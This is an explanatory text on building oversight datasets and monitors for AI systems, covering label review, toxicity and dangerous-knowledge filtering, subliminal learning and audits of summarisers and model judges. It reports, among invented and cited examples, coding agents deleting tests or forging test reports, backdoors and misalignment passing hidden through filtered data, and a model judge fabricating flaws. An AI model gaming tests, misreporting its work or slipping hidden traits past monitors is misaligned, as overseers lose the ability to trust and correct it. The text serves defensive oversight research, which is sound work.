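A dataset can keep such differences in its labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes training reward models on the share of votes each answer received. An answer with two votes out of three gets a label of 0.67, whereas a majority vote would record only that it won.

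### Sending disputed labels to people

Some projects drop the hard cases. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. This is efficient for building a general reward model, but a pipeline meant to catch serious flaws should send such cases to someone better placed to judge them.

Split votes among models are a reasonable guide to which labels a person should check. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), models voted on pairs of grammar corrections. Their label matched the human consensus in 77% of cases when the vote was unanimous and 58% when it was two to one. The test was small, with 50 pairs of each kind. Since unanimous votes still differed from the human consensus in 23% of cases, people should check some of those labels too.

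*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a system that sends most questions to a model, because the model outperforms lay raters on them, and reserves a small but critical set for people. This works only if the builder knows which questions people answer better. The following rules are a cautious starting point for an oversight dataset.

| What the cleaning step finds | Who should decide | What to store |
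|---|---|---|
| The model's output is unreadable, or the model is unsure | A person, before reviewing other items | The original label and the person's decision |
| The annotator's grades contradict the preference | The same annotator, if available | Both versions and the reason for the change |
| Several models disagree with one another | A person who hasn't seen their votes | The votes and the decision |
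| A change would remove a serious flaw | Someone with relevant knowledge, however confident the model is | The original label, the proposed change and the decision |
| Qualified people still disagree | Nobody has to choose a winner | Every vote and explanation |
| The models accept the existing label | People check a random sample | The results, kept separate from those for flagged items |

Reviewers should read the same version of the text as the original annotator and decide before they see the model's proposal. They should also be able to answer "both are defensible" or "I can't tell". *JABER* (2026) studies how to choose the next check on a label when people and models share a bias. In that situation, a reviewer with different expertise is more useful than another similar one.

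In the earlier example, the company could send all 170 proposed changes to people. If they decide correctly 95% of the time, they will approve 114 of the 120 good corrections and reject 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong changes to threat labels. Overall accuracy will be about 96%, compared with 92% when the model acts alone, and accuracy on threats will be 95%. The 30 wrong labels the model never questioned will remain, and the company can find them only by checking labels the model left unchanged.

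## Filtering flawed examples out of a dataset

A classifier or word list first scores each item, usually from 0 to 1. The pipeline then drops any item that scores above a threshold or sends it to a model for rewriting. Dropping an item leaves a reader nothing to question, unlike cleaning a label or softening a transcript.

Suppose a company has 10,000 logs from coding agents, and in 200 of them the agent deleted a test. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes 180 of the 200, along with 400 harmless logs. The remaining 9,420 are good for training a new coding agent by imitation, because the agent deleted a test in only about one in 470 of them, compared with one in 50 before.

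The same 9,420 logs are poorly suited to training a monitor, which needs examples of deleted tests. Only 20 such examples remain, all of which the filter missed. If the company labels every log that passed the filter as clean, it will train the monitor to classify the subtlest cases as harmless. Filtering can also remove every example of a rarer flaw. If only three logs show an agent forging a test report, a filter that catches 90% of such logs will probably remove all three.

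### Toxicity filters and toxicity recognition

Developers have long filtered insults, threats and obscenity out of *pretraining* data, the large body of text a language model first learns from. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of this filtering using models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored documents with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and dropped those that scored above a threshold, testing five thresholds in all. They also tried an inverse filter, which drops the *least* toxic documents.

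Models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even though every model received further training on the recognition task. The inverse filter gave the best results on every recognition dataset.

Filtering also affected ordinary question answering. These results are for C4, a large collection of web pages:

| Documents dropped | Share of C4 kept | Change in average question-answering score |
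|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |

Some of the decline may come from having less data, as Longpre and colleagues point out. But scores rose with the inverse filter, even though it removed more text than the 0.9 threshold. Toxicity classifiers also flag a lot of good writing. In a second collection, books rated unusually high for both quality and toxicity, probably because they contain well-edited sentences as well as swearing and sex.

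These models are small and old, but the trade-off still matters to anyone who builds a monitor on a model whose developer filtered its training data for another purpose.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

A model trained on toxic text may also be easier to make polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

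The researchers tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. One was *steering*, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. Another was DPO, which trains the model on preference labels. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

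| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, clean data | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. As the share of 4chan posts rose, recognition of toxic text improved steadily, while the benefit for steering peaked at about 10%.

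Strong steering looks better in the table than it should, because it damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. A fairer comparison is between medium steering on the 4chan model and strong steering on the clean one, since these did about equal damage. There, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3).

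Li and colleagues call their answer on filtering toxic data "definitive", which is too strong for evidence from one small model and one forum. The approach also assumes that the steering stays in place. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from removing the steering, which would leave the more toxic version.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a somewhat similar result for a different flaw, discussion of misbehaving AI systems in the text a model reads. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved the model's behaviour more than only filtering out that discussion. Many of the added documents showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, so the model still read about the flaw, but alongside a better response. The paper says developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples.

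### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms and flags any document containing at least two of them. The strong version drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final stage. The weak version filters the main data the same way, but a small classifier reviews the flagged documents from the final stage. The classifier cleared nearly half of them. The whole procedure used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

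The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge showed no apparent decline. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist.

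The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them. They answered well in an "open-book" test, which supplied the relevant passage with each question. A separate safeguard added after training helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with an open book. The questions also covered related, relatively harmless facts, so the results don't directly measure anyone's ability to make a weapon.

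Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to match their largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when they filtered whole documents. Token filtering also did less damage to related knowledge, such as general biology.

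Models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which seems to conflict with the results on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile such findings. Precise facts appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. A propensity such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, so a model can still acquire it after filtering, and may need to have seen the behaviour to resist it. They present this as speculation, but it fits the evidence here.

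Most of the flaws that overseers look for, such as deception, threats and shortcuts, are propensities. If the explanation is right, filtering them out of training data will offer only limited protection and will make it harder for a monitor to learn to recognize them. Even when the filter targets dangerous knowledge, the monitor may need the material that should be kept from the public model. A developer can produce one dataset with this material and one without it from the same raw archive, as long as the archive still exists.

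### Dropping, rewriting and simply having less

Rewriting flawed text could remove the offensive parts and keep the rest of the content. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared rewriting directly with deletion. BabyLMs are small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child might have heard by age 13. About 3.4% of the sentences in their training text were toxic or hateful.

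The researchers trained the same kind of model on four versions of this text. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence or phrase to one that contradicted the stereotype.

| Version of the training text | Effect on bias | Effect on language performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline |
| Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the toxic sentences | Surprisingly small reduction | Slight gain |
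| Drop the toxic sentences | Significant reduction | Slight loss |
| Drop an equal number of harmless sentences | Failed to match the reduction from dropping toxic sentences | Similar slight loss |

The last version matters because a smaller dataset can change a model regardless of which sentences were removed, and without this comparison a builder can easily credit the filter with that change. Here, the smaller size explains the loss in performance but not the reduction in bias. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing a filter for data likely to cause misalignment with random removal of half the data.

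Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting did so little because it brought Llama's own style and biases into the text. A simpler explanation is that they told the model to preserve the meaning, which may have preserved the stereotypes too. "They're all thieving scum" and "Members of that community often steal" express much the same stereotype, but a toxicity classifier will mainly flag the first. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and such small models are useful mainly for deciding what to test on larger ones.

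*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting a training corpus made a model's language substantially less toxic, with little effect on other tasks. It also warns that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity, details that a monitor for hostility would need.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing facts, with worse results. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, hoping that training on the false versions would suppress the real knowledge. Instead, it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

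### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can remove only what it detects, and some influences leave nothing visible to detect. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the experiment with which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025:

1. The researchers told a model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removed any output that referred to the trait.
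4. The researchers trained a *student*, which started as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.

The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. Misalignment also passed from a broadly misaligned teacher to its student, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

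One explanation, from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), is that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. On this account, the student learns to imitate those numbers by acquiring a similar shift, which makes it like the animal too.

This explains why the effect mainly occurs when the teacher and student share a *base model*, the trained model they both start from. In a different model, the direction that represents a love of owls has different side effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues shifted the model OLMo along its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers that Alibaba's Qwen had written with the same trait.

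The signal is also sparse. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), it depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens, and excluding those positions from training mostly stops the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds that five tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between a biased prompt and a neutral one. A person reading the data wouldn't notice these tokens, because each is ordinary and plausible where it appears.

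The effect is fragile, though. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models trained with LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one case, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 13% when it used none. When the researchers trained all of a model's weights, the effect disappeared.

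This is reassuring for some pipelines, but many developers use LoRA, and the effect also appears in models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public. The effect also extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27% to about 60%, and that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, can transfer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trains on its own outputs and a judge model's scores, and it still picks up the judge's hidden trait without ever reading the teacher's text.

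### When paraphrase blocks the transfer

If the signal lies in the choice of words, a helper model could be used to reword the data, but the helper may itself be the source of the influence. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 ordinary sentences about subjects such as microscopes. A second model rejected any paraphrase that didn't closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal.

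They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a copy with no favourite animal. The first named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than the second, and eagles 11 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were only two to three points, and the result for owls wasn't statistically significant. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

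The original sentences had nothing to do with this preference. The paraphraser added it while paraphrasing well, and its outputs would have passed a check that compared each one with its source. This is a stranger version of the problem with clean summaries of hostile threads, which still affected later replies.

Paraphrasing data that already carries a trait has had mixed results. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), Gisler and colleagues cite Draganov and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing heavily filtered text largely preserved a bias in it. That bias also passed between different base models, but Gisler and colleagues note that the text still contained subtle associations with the trait, which a paraphrase would tend to keep. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who reduced the transfer by paraphrasing the task prompts so that the student's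 prompts differed from the teacher's.

Paraphrasing is therefore most likely to block the transfer when the trait depends on particular tokens rather than on meaning, and when the paraphraser and the student have different base models. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, so a builder should test the student before relying on it.

A builder who tests the student only for the trait they are worried about may miss a related one. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

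Even careful inspection of a cleaned dataset can't prove that an influence is gone. Recording which model wrote or reworded each item helps, as does testing that model directly for unwanted traits. A builder can also train one student on the helper's output and another on the same material from a neutral helper, as Gisler and colleagues did, then compare how the two students behave on a broad range of questions.

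### Tags, held-out examples and removal reports

A pipeline can often tag a flawed item instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, so the model learns to associate the marker with such text. When the model later writes an answer, the developer can steer it away from continuations likely to produce the marker.

Li and colleagues tested two simpler tagging methods. One adds a toxicity score to the text, and the other adds a sentence saying whether the text is toxic. The user's prompt then asks for non-toxic text. These methods lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 41 to 22 and 19, but they lowered it on RTP only from 31 to 28 and 30.

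For oversight data, the main advantage of a tag is that people can reverse it. Someone training a chatbot can exclude the tagged items while someone training a monitor selects them, and either can correct a wrong tag. It is safer to store the tags in a separate field, though, because a monitor whose training text includes them will learn to look for the tag instead of the flaw.

Rathi and Radford describe another option, *loss masking*, in which the model reads the flawed passage as context but is not trained to write it. This would suit a transcript in which a user makes a threat and the assistant responds well. They used the method to suppress medical knowledge, so we can only guess whether it would work for hostility.

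If a pipeline has to delete flawed items, the builder should first set some aside to train monitors and others to test them. Both sets should come from a random sample of the raw records that people have checked, not just from what the filter caught. The builder should keep the test items out of all training data, including the data used to train the model under oversight.

Finally, the builder should report what the filter removed, by type. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content from their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which surveys 55 technical reports on language models, identifies eight filtering strategies, so a reader learns little from the word "filtered" alone. Filtering errors can also affect particular groups.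 *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites research showing that toxicity filters marginalise dialects and mentions of minority identities.

For the 10,000 agent logs, an invented report might look like this:

| Type of log | Before filtering | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted test, command visible in the log | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| Deleted test, command hidden inside a script | 30 | 12 | 40% |
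| Harmless, user writes in English | 9,200 | 250 | 3% |
| Harmless, user writes in another language | 600 | 150 | 25% |

Overall, the filter catches 90% of deleted tests and loses 4% of harmless logs. These figures don't show that it misses most of the deletions inside scripts, or that it discards a quarter of the harmless logs from people who don't write in English. In practice, the builder would estimate these numbers from a labelled sample with extra examples of the rare types.

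## Testing what a step preserves

A filter either keeps a log or removes it, so a builder can test it by counting the logs it keeps. A summary or paraphrase changes the text it keeps, so someone has to read the result to check whether each flaw is still detectable. An audit organises that reading to produce a survival rate for each type of flaw.

### The audit, step by step

1. List the flaw types that matter and decide what counts as detecting each one. Set the lowest acceptable survival rate for each type now, before anyone has seen the results.
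2. Gather examples of each type. Take natural ones from the raw archive, and make planted ones by editing clean records. Add flawless controls of similar length, language and subject.
3. Have a second person confirm that each planted flaw is really there and that the controls contain none.
4. Run the helper step with the same model, prompt and settings as in normal use.
5. Have judges label the raw and processed versions without knowing which items contain flaws. No judge should see both versions of an item. Judges must name the flaw and point to the passage that shows it.
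6. Have different judges label some of the raw versions again.
7. Match the labels item by item, then calculate the survival rate and false alarm rate for each type.
8. Repeat the test on the whole pipeline, from the raw record to the overseer's final decision.

The third step matters because data rated flawless often contains flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a critic model over ChatGPT training answers that a human annotator had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

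Testers also have to insert the flaws before the helper step runs. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes 42 reasoning traces, each shown in up to six formats and containing one manually verified error. The researchers put the errors directly into the finished formats. This can show which format makes an error easiest to find, but not whether a helper model would have kept the error while producing that format.

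Checking the last step can reveal losses that testing each part separately would miss. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. A built-in judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the automatic pass/fail check failed none of them. It responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and didn't use the judge's notes. The judge's form also had no category for most of the problems. Of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation, 113 ended up under "brand voice".

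### Two hundred planted flaws

In an invented audit, a company plants 50 flaws of each of four types in its chatbot transcripts and runs them through its summariser. The judges' labels match up as follows:

| | Flagged in the summary | Not flagged in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the raw transcript | 120 | 60 |
| Not flagged in the raw transcript | 6 | 14 |

The judges flagged 180 raw transcripts and 126 summaries. In six of the summaries, they found flaws that they hadn't found in the raw transcripts, so the survival rate is 120/180, or 67%. Dividing 126 by 180 would include those six and give 70%, which is slightly too high.

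*McNemar's test* checks whether the difference could be due to chance. It uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. If summarising made no difference to detection, a flaw would be as likely to show up only in the raw transcript as only in the summary, so the 66 disagreements would split about 33 to 33. They actually split 60 to 6. With b for the first number and c for the second, the statistic is:

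(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 6)² / 66 ≈ 44.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of audits, and a value of 44 or more in fewer than one in a billion. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact version of the test is safer.

The test doesn't measure how much was lost. If 33 flaws had shown up only in the raw transcripts and another 33 only in the summaries, the statistic would be zero, even though the summariser had hidden 33 flaws. The company therefore needs the survival rate as well, and needs it for each type:

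| Flaw type | Detected in the raw transcripts | Still detected in the summaries | Survival rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 48 | 46 | 96% | 86–99% |
| Threat | 47 | 44 | 94% | 83–98% |
| Evasive answer | 42 | 21 | 50% | 36–64% |
| Contempt | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| All | 180 | 120 | 67% | 59–73% |

The summariser keeps nearly all factual errors and threats but loses most of the contempt. The 67% average is misleading because it suggests a loss of a third in every type, and none of the four is close to that. The average also depends on how many flaws of each type the company planted. If 150 of the 180 detected flaws had been factual errors, with ten of each other type, the same summariser would have scored about 89%.

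Some of these losses may come from judges missing flaws. The 180 flaws are ones that a judge noticed, and a second judge reading the same raw transcripts would miss a few. The study of condensed company filings allowed for this by having the models read the source a second time. Suppose the company's second set of judges flags 171 of the 180 raw transcripts, or 95%. Judges then flag factual errors and threats about as often in the summaries as on a second reading of the raw transcripts, so the summariser may not be losing any. They flag evasive answers and contempt in far too few summaries for missed flaws to explain the difference.

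### What similarity scores miss

Calculating how similar each output is to its source can't replace the judges, as *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) shows. The test set contains 373 sentences from Quebec's statutes, each with a small edit that changes its legal force. Replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"), for example, turns a duty into an option. On average, the edited sentences still shared 93% of their wording with the originals.

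One version of BERTScore, a common similarity measure, gave identical sentences 1.000, unrelated sentences 0.193 and the edited ones 0.982. The edit therefore used up only about 2% of the distance between "identical" and "unrelated":

(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) ≈ 0.022

All seven measures of this type scored between 2% and 4%. An *entailment* check, which tests whether each sentence logically follows from the other, scored 67%. That makes it a better automatic screen, although Baral points out that edits like these resemble the data that entailment models are trained on, so the score may overstate how well they work.

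An overall quality rating can fail in the same way. Baral also had a DeepSeek model rate each pair out of ten for how well it preserved legal meaning, and the edited sentences averaged 6.69. A builder who accepted anything above 6 would approve many laws whose meaning had changed.

In medicine, similarity scores can even be higher for the worse text. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) reports that superficial changes to the structure of spinal scan reports lowered BERTScore by 11.5%, while reversing a negation lowered it by 6.6%. Changing "no fracture" to "fracture" would thus lower the score less than changing the layout of a correct report.

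Counts of specific losses are more useful. *CHASE* (2026) used a Claude model to compare 3,472 rewrites by a GPT model with the versions they came from. It passed 93.0%, and found fabrication in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. Someone who relies on quotations can use the last figure directly. When a text is rewritten several times, an audit should also compare the final version with the original, because comparing each version with the one before it shows only what was lost in that step.

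### How many examples

Suppose the judges detect n flaws of one type in the raw records and all n survive. If the true survival rate were s, this would happen with probability sⁿ. The builder can claim a survival rate of at least s with 95% confidence once sⁿ falls below 5%. For s = 0.95, that takes 59 flaws, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1%.

| Survival rate to support | Flaws needed if none is lost | Flaws needed if one is lost |
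|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A quick approximation, the *rule of three*, is that if none of n flaws is lost, the true loss rate is probably below 3/n.

These numbers apply to each type separately and count only flaws that judges detected in the raw records. If judges detect 90% of the planted flaws, the builder has to plant about 66 to reach 59. The examples also have to differ in substance, because 59 copies of one threat with the names changed mostly test whether the summariser can handle that one threat.

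Far fewer examples will expose a bad step. The company in the invented audit used 43 examples to learn that its summariser loses contempt, but the first ten would probably have been enough to suggest a problem. It makes sense to start with about ten of each type, fix whatever fails badly, and only then run the larger test.

When many flaw types are tested, one may look bad by chance. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, ran eight McNemar tests and used the Holm adjustment, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. A builder who audits twenty types should use the same adjustment or retest the worst few on new examples.

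### When the judge is a model

Human judges are slow, so many builders will use a model instead. Kaliutau's experiment gives reason for caution about using a model to judge rewrites. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and made one change to the certainty, frequency or precision of each, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then compared each altered passage with the original and decided whether the meaning was the same.

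In the first condition, the altered sentence was the only change to the passage. In the second, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage. The third used the same rewordings but gave the judge a short checklist, including qualifications, frequency and certainty. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passage.

| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
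|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The altered sentence was identical in all three conditions, but rewording its surroundings made every judge more likely to approve it. DeepSeek approved one passage even though it had detected the change, which it called a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". This is a good reason to define in advance what counts as a flaw and to include the definition in the judge's prompt.

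The checklist required few resources and worked well, but it may also make judges reject good rewrites. Fully reworded passages with the meaning intact would have tested this, but the study included none. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading was different, which hints at a problem.

A judge may also miss the same errors as the helper model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they mark wrong answers correct when they would have given the same answers. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider.

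An audit can make a step look better than it is if the judge and the step miss the same cases. Suppose a model judge doesn't recognise sarcasm, so it detects only the 10 crudest of the 50 contemptuous transcripts. If the summariser tends to keep crude insults, 9 of those 10 may survive, for a survival rate of 90%. That calculation leaves out the other 40 transcripts. The builder should therefore also report the judge's detection rate on the raw transcripts, which here is 20%, too low for the judge to be a useful test of contempt.

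Earlier results showed that model judges tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them helps little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and as much as 2.9 would on a dataset of safety preferences. When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

The better remedy is to have people label a random sample of the audit, including items that the model judge passed. Two people should read each sampled item, because careful readers also miss things. When two annotators labelled the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, they agreed that eight were defective and disagreed about eight others. In seven of those disagreements, one annotator had caught a real defect that the other had missed.

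Model judges can also report flaws that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors and absurd statements in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. When it had too many papers to check at once, it invented absurdities in the same style, including a "telepathic squirrel". An audit could mistake an invented finding for a flaw that survived the step. Giving the judge one item at a time reduces the risk, and a simple program can check that the words the judge quotes appear in the text.

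### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws are useful because the builder knows exactly where they are, but a step that preserves them may not preserve natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested planted and natural errors separately when they audited a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers it has low confidence in. They planted failures in correct answers to test whether each of the system's checks caught the failure it was built for. They also tested whether the system's confidence score could distinguish its right answers from its own mistakes. On 1,534 questions, the score did so only weakly. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

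Natural errors might be harder to catch than planted ones because a planted error tends to break something visible, such as a number that doesn't match the data. In Venkat and Anjali's example of what a natural error might look like, a query counts the sites in a state that hold a certain chemical. The arithmetic is right and nothing looks broken, but the query returns 2 instead of 213 because staff stopped filling in the location column years ago.

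Planted flaws can also be harder to spot than natural ones. For the study by McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural bugs used for comparison, and people found them harder to spot. The natural bugs came from answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear problem, so they were all bugs that somebody could find. A builder who collects natural examples from past incident reports will introduce the same bias and overestimate how well subtle flaws survive.

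The study also provides a good method for making planted flaws subtle. The researchers gave contractors access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors also explained each bug as they inserted it, and raters later used these explanations to know what to look for. To check that the edits weren't obvious, the researchers trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the small ones struggled. Builders of oversight pipelines can use all three ideas, but they should test subtlety on the raw record, with a model other than the helper. If they keep only the flaws that the helper loses, they will measure zero survival for any step.

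An audit should report planted and natural flaws separately. If a step keeps the threats in 94% of planted cases and 60% of natural ones, the 60% figure is a better guide to real use, and the difference suggests that the planted threats were too obvious.

### Correcting an observed rate

A builder who knows how often a pipeline misses flaws can estimate how common a flaw really is. Suppose a monitor reads summaries of 10,000 transcripts and flags 80, or 0.8%. In an earlier test with known answers, the same monitor flagged the summaries of 120 out of 200 flawed transcripts and 4 out of 2,000 flawless ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of flawed items it flags, is therefore 60%, and its false alarm rate is 0.2%. The 40% it misses can include flaws the summariser left out as well as flaws the monitor overlooked.

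The correction comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening by Rogan and Gladen:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

= (0.8% − 0.2%) / (60% − 0.2%) ≈ 1.0%

To check this, suppose 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are flawed. The monitor flags 60 of them and about 20 of the other 9,900, for a total of about 80.

The estimate needs a margin of error, because the sensitivity and the false alarm rate are estimates too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for one, which here produces a range of about 0.5% to 1.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the flawless controls. If the company had tested only 500 of them and seen one false alarm, the estimated false alarm rate would be the same, but the range would run from 0 to 1.7%. When a flaw is rare, nearly every item is flawless, so a tiny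 error in the false alarm rate has a large effect, much as in the base-rate problem described earlier. A builder in this position should put more effort into adding controls than into planting extra flaws.

The correction can't work if the monitor flags nothing, because putting an observed rate of zero into the formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. In one batch of 100 conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined, the automatic check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, which only independent reading could have revealed.

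A similar problem arises when the observed rate is below the false alarm rate, which makes the estimate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a classifier with a false alarm rate of 3.2% and replaces any negative estimate with zero. That is reasonable as long as readers understand that this zero means "too rare for this classifier to measure".

The formula divides by the difference between the sensitivity and the false alarm rate, so it also becomes unstable when the sensitivity is barely higher. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting this difference before trusting any corrected figure. The difference can vary a lot with the material being judged. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, the difference was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's.

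Finally, the monitor's measured sensitivity has to hold for natural flaws. If the company measured 60% on planted flaws but the monitor catches only 20% of natural flaws, the same 80 flags imply a true rate of about 3.0%.

### Reading raw records and bypassing the step

An audit can test only for flaws that someone thought to list. To find the rest, people have to read a random sample of raw records, preferably before they see the processed versions, which could influence what they notice. If an unlisted flaw occurs in 1% of transcripts, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Any flaws the readers find go on the list for the next audit.

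A *bypass test* measures how the helper step changes the overseer's decisions. Overseers review the same records with and without the step. A model can read both versions in separate sessions, but with human overseers, different people should read each version, with the same amount of time per batch. The time limit matters because the judges in an audit read carefully, whereas a real overseer may not finish a long raw log.

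The result can therefore favour the helper, as it did when Tian and colleagues tested two-level summaries. A step with a survival rate of 90% may still be worth keeping if tired overseers would miss half of the flaws without it.

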